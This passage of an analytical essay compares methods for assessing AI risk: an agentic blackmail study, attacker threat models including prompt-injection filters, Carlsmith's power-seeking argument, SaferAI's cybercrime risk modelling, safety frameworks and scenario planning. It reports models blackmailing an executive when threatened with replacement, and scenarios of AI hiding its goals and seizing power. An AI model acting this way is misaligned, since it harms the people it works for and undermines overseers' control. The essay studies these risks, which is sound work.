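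The researchers also removed the threat of replacement from some versions of the story and the conflict over goals from others, to test whether either one alone could produce harmful behavior. In a separate test, they prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's beliefs, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect how it reached its decision.

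The defense works for the claim that a model can choose blackmail without being asked to. But the 96 percent figure describes how models behave inside one story, not how often office agents will blackmail anyone. Estimating that would also require the probability that a real company will present a model with the same threat, secret and lack of alternatives, which is missing here as it was for Hadley. Summerfield's demand for controls is the more useful half of the criticism, since a contrived scenario with a good comparison can still show what causes the behavior.

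Kokotajlo wrote a version of this dispute into his 2021 essay. In the 2025 he imagined, researchers set up situations in which an AI can gain by betraying people, and some AIs press a button marked "kill all humans". The press gets excited, but few people are persuaded, because other researchers can set up situations in which the AIs refuse to press the button or announce that Islam is true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he included the line about religion as a control group, because if a tester can get a model to say anything at all, its pressing the button means less. He later tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing.

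## The case for formal threat and risk models

The blackmail study measured what 16 models did in one invented office. People who prefer formal models instead write down the conditions before telling any story, so that others can dispute them, change them one at a time and sometimes put numbers on them. Security researchers do this by describing an attacker precisely enough to test a defense. Analysts who worry about AI escaping human control break that worry into premises. Risk modelers estimate how much harm a type of attack does in a year, and how much AI adds to it.

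### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

Much of the research on attacking machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it slightly. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows how precisely a researcher can state an attacker's goal. Let C(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, y the correct class and x′ the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, where y* is a class the attacker chose beforehand. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to misread a stop sign in any way has an untargeted goal. Someone who needs them to read it as a speed limit has a targeted goal, which is harder to achieve because, if the classifier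 has 1,000 classes, only one of the 999 wrong answers will do.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what attackers can see from what they can alter, which are easy to confuse. For example, a former employee may remember every detail of a model but be unable to alter it. Someone who uploads pictures to a public collection may be able to corrupt a model that is later trained on them, even without knowing anything about it.

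Researchers define the attacker's budget in several ways. In research on images, it is usually a cap on the size of the change, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under one common measure, an ε of 8 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other researchers limit how many times the attacker may query the model. Money gets less attention, though *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggests cost as a further dimension. Cost matters a good deal in a case like Hadley's, because a fake review costs almost nothing and the fraudster can post a thousand and wait.

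A stated threat model makes a defense testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Suppose a supplier sells Colin Wray a filter that "stops prompt injection" without specifying a threat model. Two testers then try to break it, and neither result settles whether the filter works. The first uses the agent's standing instructions to get past it, but the supplier replies that no real attacker would have those, and can say something similar after every later failure. The second ignores the filter and breaks into the mail server, which no filter could have prevented.

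Now suppose the supplier claims that the filter blocks at least 95 percent of attempts by an attacker who can post up to 2,000 characters on a public page and knows which model Hadley uses, but can't see the standing instructions. If 30 of 100 such attempts get through, the claim is wrong and the supplier can't explain the failures away.

Specifying the attacker and goal also shows which attack success rates should not be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across different attackers or goals. An attack that makes a warehouse robot drop boxes in 90 percent of trials may be a smaller problem than one that sends it down a path of the attacker's choosing in 40 percent.

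The attacker in a formal threat model may still be unrealistic, so a defense can meet its specification exactly and fail against the crude methods that Microsoft's red team found effective.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Misaligned AI fits this template badly. A security researcher assigns the attacker a goal, but the main dispute about misaligned AI is whether a system would acquire such a goal. Analysts have therefore broken the argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject separately.

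The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately how gaining power would affect those plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worried that a system whose objectives had gone slightly wrong might seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective.

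He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
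| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. His intermediate figures imply that a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, was two and a half times as likely as a permanent loss of human power. He thought people might well contain the damage, for instance by recalling products or passing laws, but he was far from certain they would.

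His reasons for doubting each premise are more useful than the numbers. On the third, he pointed out that developers only need an AI that behaves well in the situations it will actually face, not in every imaginable one, and he found it hard to say how difficult that would be. He doubted the fourth partly because smaller failures, or warning shots, would alarm people into fixing the problem.

Carlsmith didn't trust the total much. It ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he entered low and high estimates for the premises, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

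That note gives a new total but no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell what changed his mind. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 percent would be enough to explain the new total. So would raising the first to 80, the third to 55 and the fifth to 50, which gives about 11 percent. These quite different changes of opinion would call for different responses.

The structure has helped other people specify which claims they are discussing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and marks the ones it examines. The premises also avoid a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares had with Sable, where critics could argue about the cancer virus. Premise 5 doesn't mention a weapon and covers every route by which people could lose control. Carlsmith still felt that he was describing "a very specific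 way things could go", and that such visions usually turn out wrong.

### The multiple-stage objection

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that estimate "much too low". A general reason to suspect such estimates had circulated since at least March 2016, when the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* discussed Yudkowsky's account of it.

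Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an explanatory article that quotes Yudkowsky extensively, illustrates the problem with an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still face even odds at the next. Arbital doesn't object to the low starting estimate, since the nomination surprised many people.

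This mistake is easy to make because one hidden fact can affect several stages. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of two failures has a 90 percent chance if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each failure then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying gives 25 percent for both. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41 percent. The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so once it has happened, the second has an 82 percent chance. Someone who only imagines the first failure may not raise their estimate of the second nearly that far.

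Other habits also lower the estimate. People avoid extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who never goes above 80 percent can't give a ten-stage argument more than 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, however obvious the stages are. A skeptic can always lower the figure further by thinking of another stage. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight Silver had expected in the sixth. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach was "a doomed methodology".

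Carlsmith anticipated the objection and listed most of these biases himself. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide the number of things that have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes really do have many requirements. He also redid the calculation with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

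The multiplication itself is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The objection is about the numbers people put in, and it counts most against anyone reassured by a small final probability. Carlsmith was not, since he called 5 percent disturbingly high and said his estimate was probably a lower bound. A better test than his would give the short and long versions to different people, so that nobody could deliberately make the answers agree.

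### Harm per year

Nobody can count past AI takeovers, but police forces, insurers and security companies do count cybercrimes. That makes cybercrime a natural place to attempt what Carlsmith couldn't, an estimate with some historical data behind it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published such a method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines risk as

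frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success.

The frequency of deliberate AI misuse is the number of actors times the number of attempts each makes in a year. Here is an invented calculation for gangs that steal customer lists and send false invoices.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 100 |
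| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $8 million | $30 million |

The expected loss rises by a factor of 3.75, and most of the increase comes from the extra attempts. A filter that cut the success rate to 1 percent would reduce the loss to $10 million, still above the baseline. Someone who looked only at whether AI makes each attack better would miss the effect of the extra attempts.

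Modelers usually lay out the sequence as a fault tree or an event tree. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backward to its causes. For a fraudster to get Hadley's records, the agent must encounter the planted text, obey it, and have access to the database, and the outgoing message must get through. All of these must happen, so modelers multiply their probabilities. The agent could encounter the text on a web page or in an email. If the chances are 10 and 20 percent and independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. An event tree starts with an early event, such as the agent opening the page, and works forward. It branches at each point where a safeguard could hold or fail, until every branch ends in an outcome with its own probability.

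### The six steps

SaferAI's method begins by choosing scenarios. The modelers combine types of actor, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in their cyber example, and then remove those that are rare, unrealistic or redundant. For actors, they use a five-level RAND scale, from hobbyists to the most important operations of the most capable states.

They next divide each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate. If the steps are few and broad, experts have to keep too much in their heads at once. But more detail can make a model less accurate, even when every step in it is reasonable, because a model with many narrow steps leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for without thinking about it. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same attack, so that their combined answers describe an attack nobody could carry out.

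The third step is to estimate the baseline from historical rates, case studies and expert review. To see whether a reviewer would notice errors, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was small.

The modelers then needed some measure of what AI can do, and they chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Testing people with and without AI would be more direct, but it is expensive, and the results go out of date when the next model appears.

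The fifth step is to estimate uplift from benchmark results. No data connect a score on a hacking test to the number of successful thefts, so SaferAI asks experts. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to write a certain kind of malicious program if a given task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. SaferAI collects the answers through structured elicitation, a procedure meant to prevent the most confident expert from deciding the result. Each expert first works alone and states the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers privately, and the modelers combine the revised answers.

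Monte Carlo simulation comes last and carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible losses instead of one figure. In each run, SaferAI takes all the values from the same expert, which keeps that expert's assumptions together.

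This method also multiplies a long chain of probabilities, so the multiple-stage objection applies to it. The experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, which helps if they really manage to imagine that success. Uplift is also less affected because it is a ratio. If a habit of avoiding extreme numbers shrinks the estimates with and without AI by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio, but it doesn't cancel out of the totals in dollars.

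### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They divided the attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of 14 types of attacker action, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. To measure AI's abilities, they used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that people were paid to find.

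In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected annual loss above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, which the estimators attributed to AI's skill at researching victims and writing personal emails. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise expected losses considerably further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps beginners or experts more. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, so my invented gangs would be unusual.

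The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and attacks on large companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One explanation is that a clumsy AI tool hinders a skilled attacker. Another is that the estimators often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very large losses from the calculation and lowered the average.

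SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates. Nine accepted, which was enough to cover only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates for it. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts with different backgrounds.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences accumulate, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The choice of estimator may therefore matter as much as the choice of AI system being modeled. Some human estimates also had flaws. One person seems to have overlooked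 the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons between scenarios are somewhat safer, unless the language model misjudges some kinds of crime more than others. Nobody can check whether it does, because there are human estimates for only one scenario.

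### What the numbers are good for

Even rough models have advantages over a collection of stories. The organizers of the AI vignettes workshops had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write. A grid of actors, targets and attacks provides one, and its empty cells show which combinations have not been covered. But SaferAI fills the grid partly by looking at what has been common in the past, and it concedes that this may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a program that spreads by itself. SaferAI also made each of its nine scenarios narrow enough to estimate, so it could not add them together into a figure for all cybercrime. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios would therefore have to be large.

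Numerical estimates also make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have very different estimates in mind. In the ransomware study, experts differed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities diverged further when they imagined more capable AI. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such cap. A funder can still use the result to decide which question to study next.

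Regulators can compare a risk with a safety limit if it is expressed in units of harm. For example, American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. To apply a similar limit to an AI model using its score on a hacking benchmark, someone would first have to convert that score into an estimate of damage.

Formal models make predictions that can be publicly shown to be wrong, which is their main advantage for anyone judging them later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and yearly losses stay flat, the modelers have to explain why. SaferAI predicts, for example, that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, and that the increase will be large enough for companies that track cybercrime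 to notice. SaferAI criticizes other people's assessments for using words like "substantial", so a fair test would have to use the figure in its underlying model. A rise wouldn't prove the model right, because AI, defenses and the criminal economy all change at the same time.

### Where the method runs out

The most serious limit is the shortage of data on harm traceable to AI. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often hide their losses. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Expert judgment fills the gaps, so a result reported to three decimal places can still depend mostly on what nine people thought plausible.

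SaferAI does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks, which build up through many small effects over time. In its example, labor market disruption, there is no attacker to count, no moment when an attempt succeeds, and no agreed point at which the harm has happened. This limit excludes much of what practitioner scenarios describe, including the way people in AI 2027 gradually hand decisions to machines.

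SaferAI thinks the method should extend to loss of control, but hasn't tested this. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of AI, so the baseline is zero and uplift, as a ratio, is undefined. A modeler would have to estimate an absolute probability instead, and would face the same problem as Carlsmith.

The cyber models also assume that defenders don't respond to the new attacks and that attackers can use the AI as though it had no safeguards. A good scenario writer would probably have considered the defenders' response, because the story couldn't continue without it. SaferAI defends the second assumption by arguing that determined people can still get around most safeguards. The models are also weak on rare disasters, because asking experts about average losses tends to underestimate a risk dominated by a few enormous events. SaferAI recommends modeling those events separately.

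### What companies and regulators ask for

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks. These frameworks usually consist of if-then rules: if a model reaches a certain level of ability in testing, the company will put certain protections in place. A risk model should explain why those protections are enough for that level, and without such a model the threshold is hard to justify.

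The EU's Code of Practice calls for this missing part. Chin reports that the Code covers four types of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation.

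Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probability estimates with some requirements that don't depend on them. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to survive a particular accident, however unlikely it is. AI developers can't yet give guarantees of that kind, because nobody designs the inner workings of a trained system piece by piece. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI that developers can prove is safe. In the meantime, they suggest that regulators require developers to model risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance.

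Current frameworks are a long way from this. In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, and plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described research still to be done. The frameworks also leave companies plenty of room to change their minds. Many say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but not who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

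SaferAI judged these companies by its own idea of good practice, and three of the reviewers also helped write its risk modeling method. The reviewers scored whether written commitments existed, not their quality or whether the companies keep them, so a careful company with a short policy would do badly. It is fairer to compare the companies with what at least one of them already does. A framework that combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54 percent overall, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Copying would help least with analyzing and evaluating risk, where the same combination reaches only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it will accept, so even with a perfectly accurate estimate of annual damage, these companies would have no limit of their own to compare it with.

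## The case for scenarios as preparation, and whether they change decisions

A company that can't estimate its risks still has to make plans. Scenario planners try to help, and they consider a scenario useful if it leads to better plans, whether or not it comes true. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) compares the method to a flight simulator, where pilots rehearse many emergencies so that they are ready if one occurs.

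Unlike a forecast, a scenario written as preparation can succeed even if events go another way. It fails if nobody plans differently after reading it, or if they plan worse.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

Planners have at least 23 ways of creating scenarios, according to Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. The standard one in many fields crosses two uncertainties to get four futures. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, divide it into eight stages. Planners choose an issue, list the forces that could affect it, and draw diagrams of how those forces influence one another. For each diagram, they describe the two most extreme outcomes they find plausible. They rank the diagrams by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it matters, keep the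 top two, and combine their outcomes in four ways. Then they label each combination and write a story for it.

Suppose Colin Wray had done this before giving Hadley's sales agents access to the customer database. He might have asked whether attacks on office agents would stay rare or become routine, and whether agents would remain a convenience or become essential because customers expected quotes within minutes. He could then have tested three plans.

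| Plan | Rare attacks, agents a convenience | Routine attacks, agents a convenience | Rare attacks, agents essential | Routine attacks, agents essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents the whole database | Saves time | Loses records for little benefit | Wins orders | Wins orders, then loses records |
| Use no agents | Costs little | Avoids the attacks | Loses orders | Loses orders |
| Let agents open one customer's record at a time | Saves a little time | Limits the damage | Wins most orders | Wins most orders and limits the damage |

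Planners call the third plan robust because it doesn't go badly wrong in any of the four futures, even though it is the best choice in only one.

Wray would also choose signals to watch, such as the number of attacks his insurer reports each quarter or the number of customers who complain about slow quotes. Schoemaker and Phadnis compare such signals to rainfall high on a mountain, which can be an early sign of flooding in the valley. They recommend plans that can change when the signals do, such as building a factory in stages. But people can misread a signal if they have only one future in mind. During the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a submarine captain returning to the harbor heard muffled explosions on shore and guessed that somebody was blasting a new road.

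The method's main weakness is that the table has no probabilities. Suppose the third plan costs Hadley £20,000 a year in staff time and would prevent a breach costing £200,000. It pays for itself only if such a breach would otherwise happen more than once every ten years on average, and Wray can't tell from the four futures whether it would. If he adopts the plan because it works in all of them, he implicitly assumes that the bad ones are likely enough to justify its cost.

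### What happened at Shell

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. In the usual story, Shell wrote scenarios from the late 1960s, which helped it respond well when oil prices suddenly rose in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) repeats a short version of this story and adds that by 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning.

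Schoemaker and Phadnis give a different account of Shell's scenarios. Around 1970, a small group of planners in London wrote the first ones without involving enough of the company's top leaders. One scenario anticipated the tripling of oil prices that followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but the company ignored them all. Senior leaders took more responsibility for later scenarios, which had far more influence, although Schoemaker and Phadnis think they were perhaps less farsighted. Shell also had to train its staff and redesign its planning system before the method became established.

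If this account is right, Shell's accurate scenario helped nobody, and the later ones that did help were less impressive. That supports the idea that accuracy and usefulness are separate, but it weakens the best-known example of a scenario preparing a company for a crisis. The oil price scenario is also not strong evidence that the planners could predict the future, because a group that writes several very different futures has a good chance of producing one that later looks prophetic. Shell's planners failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

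Schoemaker and Phadnis describe two other cases in which scenarios had little effect, both involving scenarios written by people who didn't have to act on them. Managers at a large American transportation company wrote scenarios about electric trucks but were reluctant to show them to top executives, and one engineer worried that they would seem like fiction. At a city water utility, most of the managers who received scenarios of supply and demand didn't know what to do with them. When someone proposed a new round ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

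Their main success story is a chemical company, Alchemy. In about 2011 it tested its supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios and gave priority to projects that could succeed in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects were advancing smoothly, and Alchemy was suspending the ones that suited only one scenario. A scenario planner would expect this result, but projects with priority tend to get more money and attention, so they might have done better even if the scenarios were a poor way to choose them.

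### Sets of futures for AI

Several organizations have written sets of scenarios about AI. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five, including some in which AI stops improving much. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also presents five, written for officials in every department.

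| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | Jobs in Britain | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Losses mainly in junior roles and a few sectors | Defenses generally keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Heavy layoffs in the most exposed sectors | Attackers outpace defenders, often using models that anyone can download |
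| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Stable unemployment and many new roles | Mostly good, after dangerous incidents led to progress |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Mostly good, though serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Unemployment higher than in a recession | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

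The office wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023. It chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from how widely people use AI. The choice of scenarios still depends partly on what the voters found interesting.

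The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and test them. Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, few people need the program. In Augmented Growth, the department can train them for plenty of new roles. In Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, often ones that involve manual skill or human contact, and falling tax revenue makes the program harder to fund. The department might therefore add courses in construction and care work, and decide now how it would pay for them in a slump.

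A set of scenarios explains less about the order of events, and why one leads to another, than a single long story such as AI 2027. The British scenarios mostly describe the year 2030 under six headings and include few dated events, one of which is a fall in the market value of AI companies in 2028. However, a set makes it harder to mistake one route for the only one. Like AI 2027, Take-Off includes an arms race, a leaked memo and an AI with hidden goals, but readers see it alongside four other futures.

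Although the office says that its scenarios are not predictions, anything that happens in all five is in practice a prediction, because a plan tested against the set is never tested against the alternative. AI improves in all five, and even the lowest score on the office's capability scale describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The range can also go out of date. The earlier set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, included a scenario titled AI Disappoints. The office replaced it with Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint.

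Users can narrow the range further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it took advanced AI as given and used only the last three futures in the table. This was reasonable, because AI has improved quickly and the department mainly wanted to know how the health system would use it. But a hospital plan that works in all three futures could still fail if the AI it depends on arrives five years late.

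### Three workshops with freight experts

The best evidence on whether scenarios change experts' judgments comes from three one-day workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran at American transport agencies. The agencies had real decisions to make about highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They invited experts, including freight company owners, executives at large firms and government planners, and told them their opinions would inform the agencies' plans.

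A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about the proposed investments. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to a scenario, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group, and sent out brochures describing the scenarios. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region, and voted with poker chips on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. The experts then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, they watched the videos for all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

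Study I, at a state transport department, covered 16 investments. Between the first and last questionnaires, the experts changed 189 of 343 judgments, or 55 percent. In Study II, which covered 15 investments at an ocean port, they changed 198 of 285, or 69 percent. These changes included switches between yes and no as well as changes only in confidence. Average confidence in Study II rose slightly, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

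The workshops had no control group, so the totals don't show how many participants changed their answers because of the scenarios. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and these participants had also spent a day talking to other experts, so some would have changed their answers without any scenario. Study II's higher figure may be partly due to its questionnaire, which offered seven levels of confidence instead of Study I's four and so registered smaller shifts.

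The direction of the changes is more informative. After working with one scenario, experts in Study II changed 62 judgments about investments that suited it, 39 of them in the investment's favor. They also changed 70 judgments about investments that were wasteful in it, 48 of them against the investment. Random inconsistency wouldn't normally produce this pattern. But the researchers classified investments as useful or wasteful based on each group's own votes that morning, so some experts may just have been sticking to their vote or agreeing with their group. People who had been certain at the start changed 19 of 52 judgments, or 37 percent, compared with 71 percent overall.

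In Study III, 27 experts at a federal agency recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. For each type, they chose among four options, ranging from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that type (the most flexible). Recommendations for specific projects fell from 229 of 351 before the workshop to 176 after the experts had seen all the scenarios. Recommendations for the most flexible option rose from 26 to 40, and for the next most flexible from 43 to 81.

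The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and spending a day on contrasting futures was a fairly clear hint that flexibility was the right answer. Half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible option. Schoemaker and Phadnis later wrote that the scenarios led the experts toward flexible approaches, which makes the shift sound larger than it was. Flexibility also isn't always an improvement. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts may have kept choosing specific projects because American roads and bridges were in poor condition and needed work under any scenario.

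### Students, confidence and framing

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment, all with students. Two measured confidence and got opposite results. In 1993, Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's market share, giving a range they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, a sign that they had become less confident. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts decades ahead, on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who had used scenarios became more confident than a control group.

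Phadnis and colleagues offer two possible explanations: only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and the MBA students were more familiar with their subjects. Their own finding, that average confidence stayed the same, is a third answer, but the average could stay the same even if an expert became surer about a railway and less sure about a port. It is also unclear which result a scenario planner should want, because wider ranges help people who were overconfident but make other people's estimates needlessly vague. The only way to know which has happened is to compare the ranges with what actually occurs.

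The third experiment, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf in 2013, tested whether scenarios reduce framing bias, the tendency to judge the same option differently depending on how it is worded. For example, patients may react differently to a 90 percent chance of surviving surgery than to a 10 percent chance of dying. Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or none. Using scenarios reduced the bias, and students also rated their own decisions as better. Random assignment makes the reduction in bias fairly convincing for these students. The self-ratings are less convincing, because people who have put work into a decision have a reason to think well of it.

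Better experiments are scarce partly because they are hard to run. Derbyshire and colleagues explained in 2023 that an experimenter would have to randomly assign some of a company's executives to scenario planning and stop them from discussing it with the rest. Many researchers also doubt that a simplified experiment can reproduce how a real organization makes strategy, so they prefer case studies. One study compared whole companies and found that those using scenario planning grew faster and made more profit, but successful firms may simply have more time for it. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that the field can't rely on Shell's success forever, and suggest running the same exercise inside several real companies and comparing the results.

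The few existing results are in dispute. Schoemaker had suggested that scenarios affect people's ranges because a connected story makes an outcome feel more likely. Derbyshire and colleagues wrote that neither the freight workshops nor their own experiment had replicated his findings, and Schoemaker objected that they had misrepresented the workshops. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in a reply, also titled *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, that the workshops had used a different scenario process and that no single experiment could settle the question.

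Scenario planners typically ask for "plausible" extremes because they think the word will stretch people's imaginations further than "probable" would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper. They recruited 264 graduates online, showed them diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths and British house prices, and asked for a high and a low value that would be surprising, plausible or probable, depending on the group.

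The median house cost about £264,000 at the time. When participants who saw the simpler diagram were asked for surprising high and low values for the following year, their answers were £174,000 apart on average. The gap was £100,000 for plausible values and £66,000 for probable ones. With a more complicated diagram, the surprising gap was £213,000, and the plausible and probable gaps were almost the same, at £83,000 and £85,000. For COVID-19 deaths, the difference between plausible and probable wasn't statistically significant.

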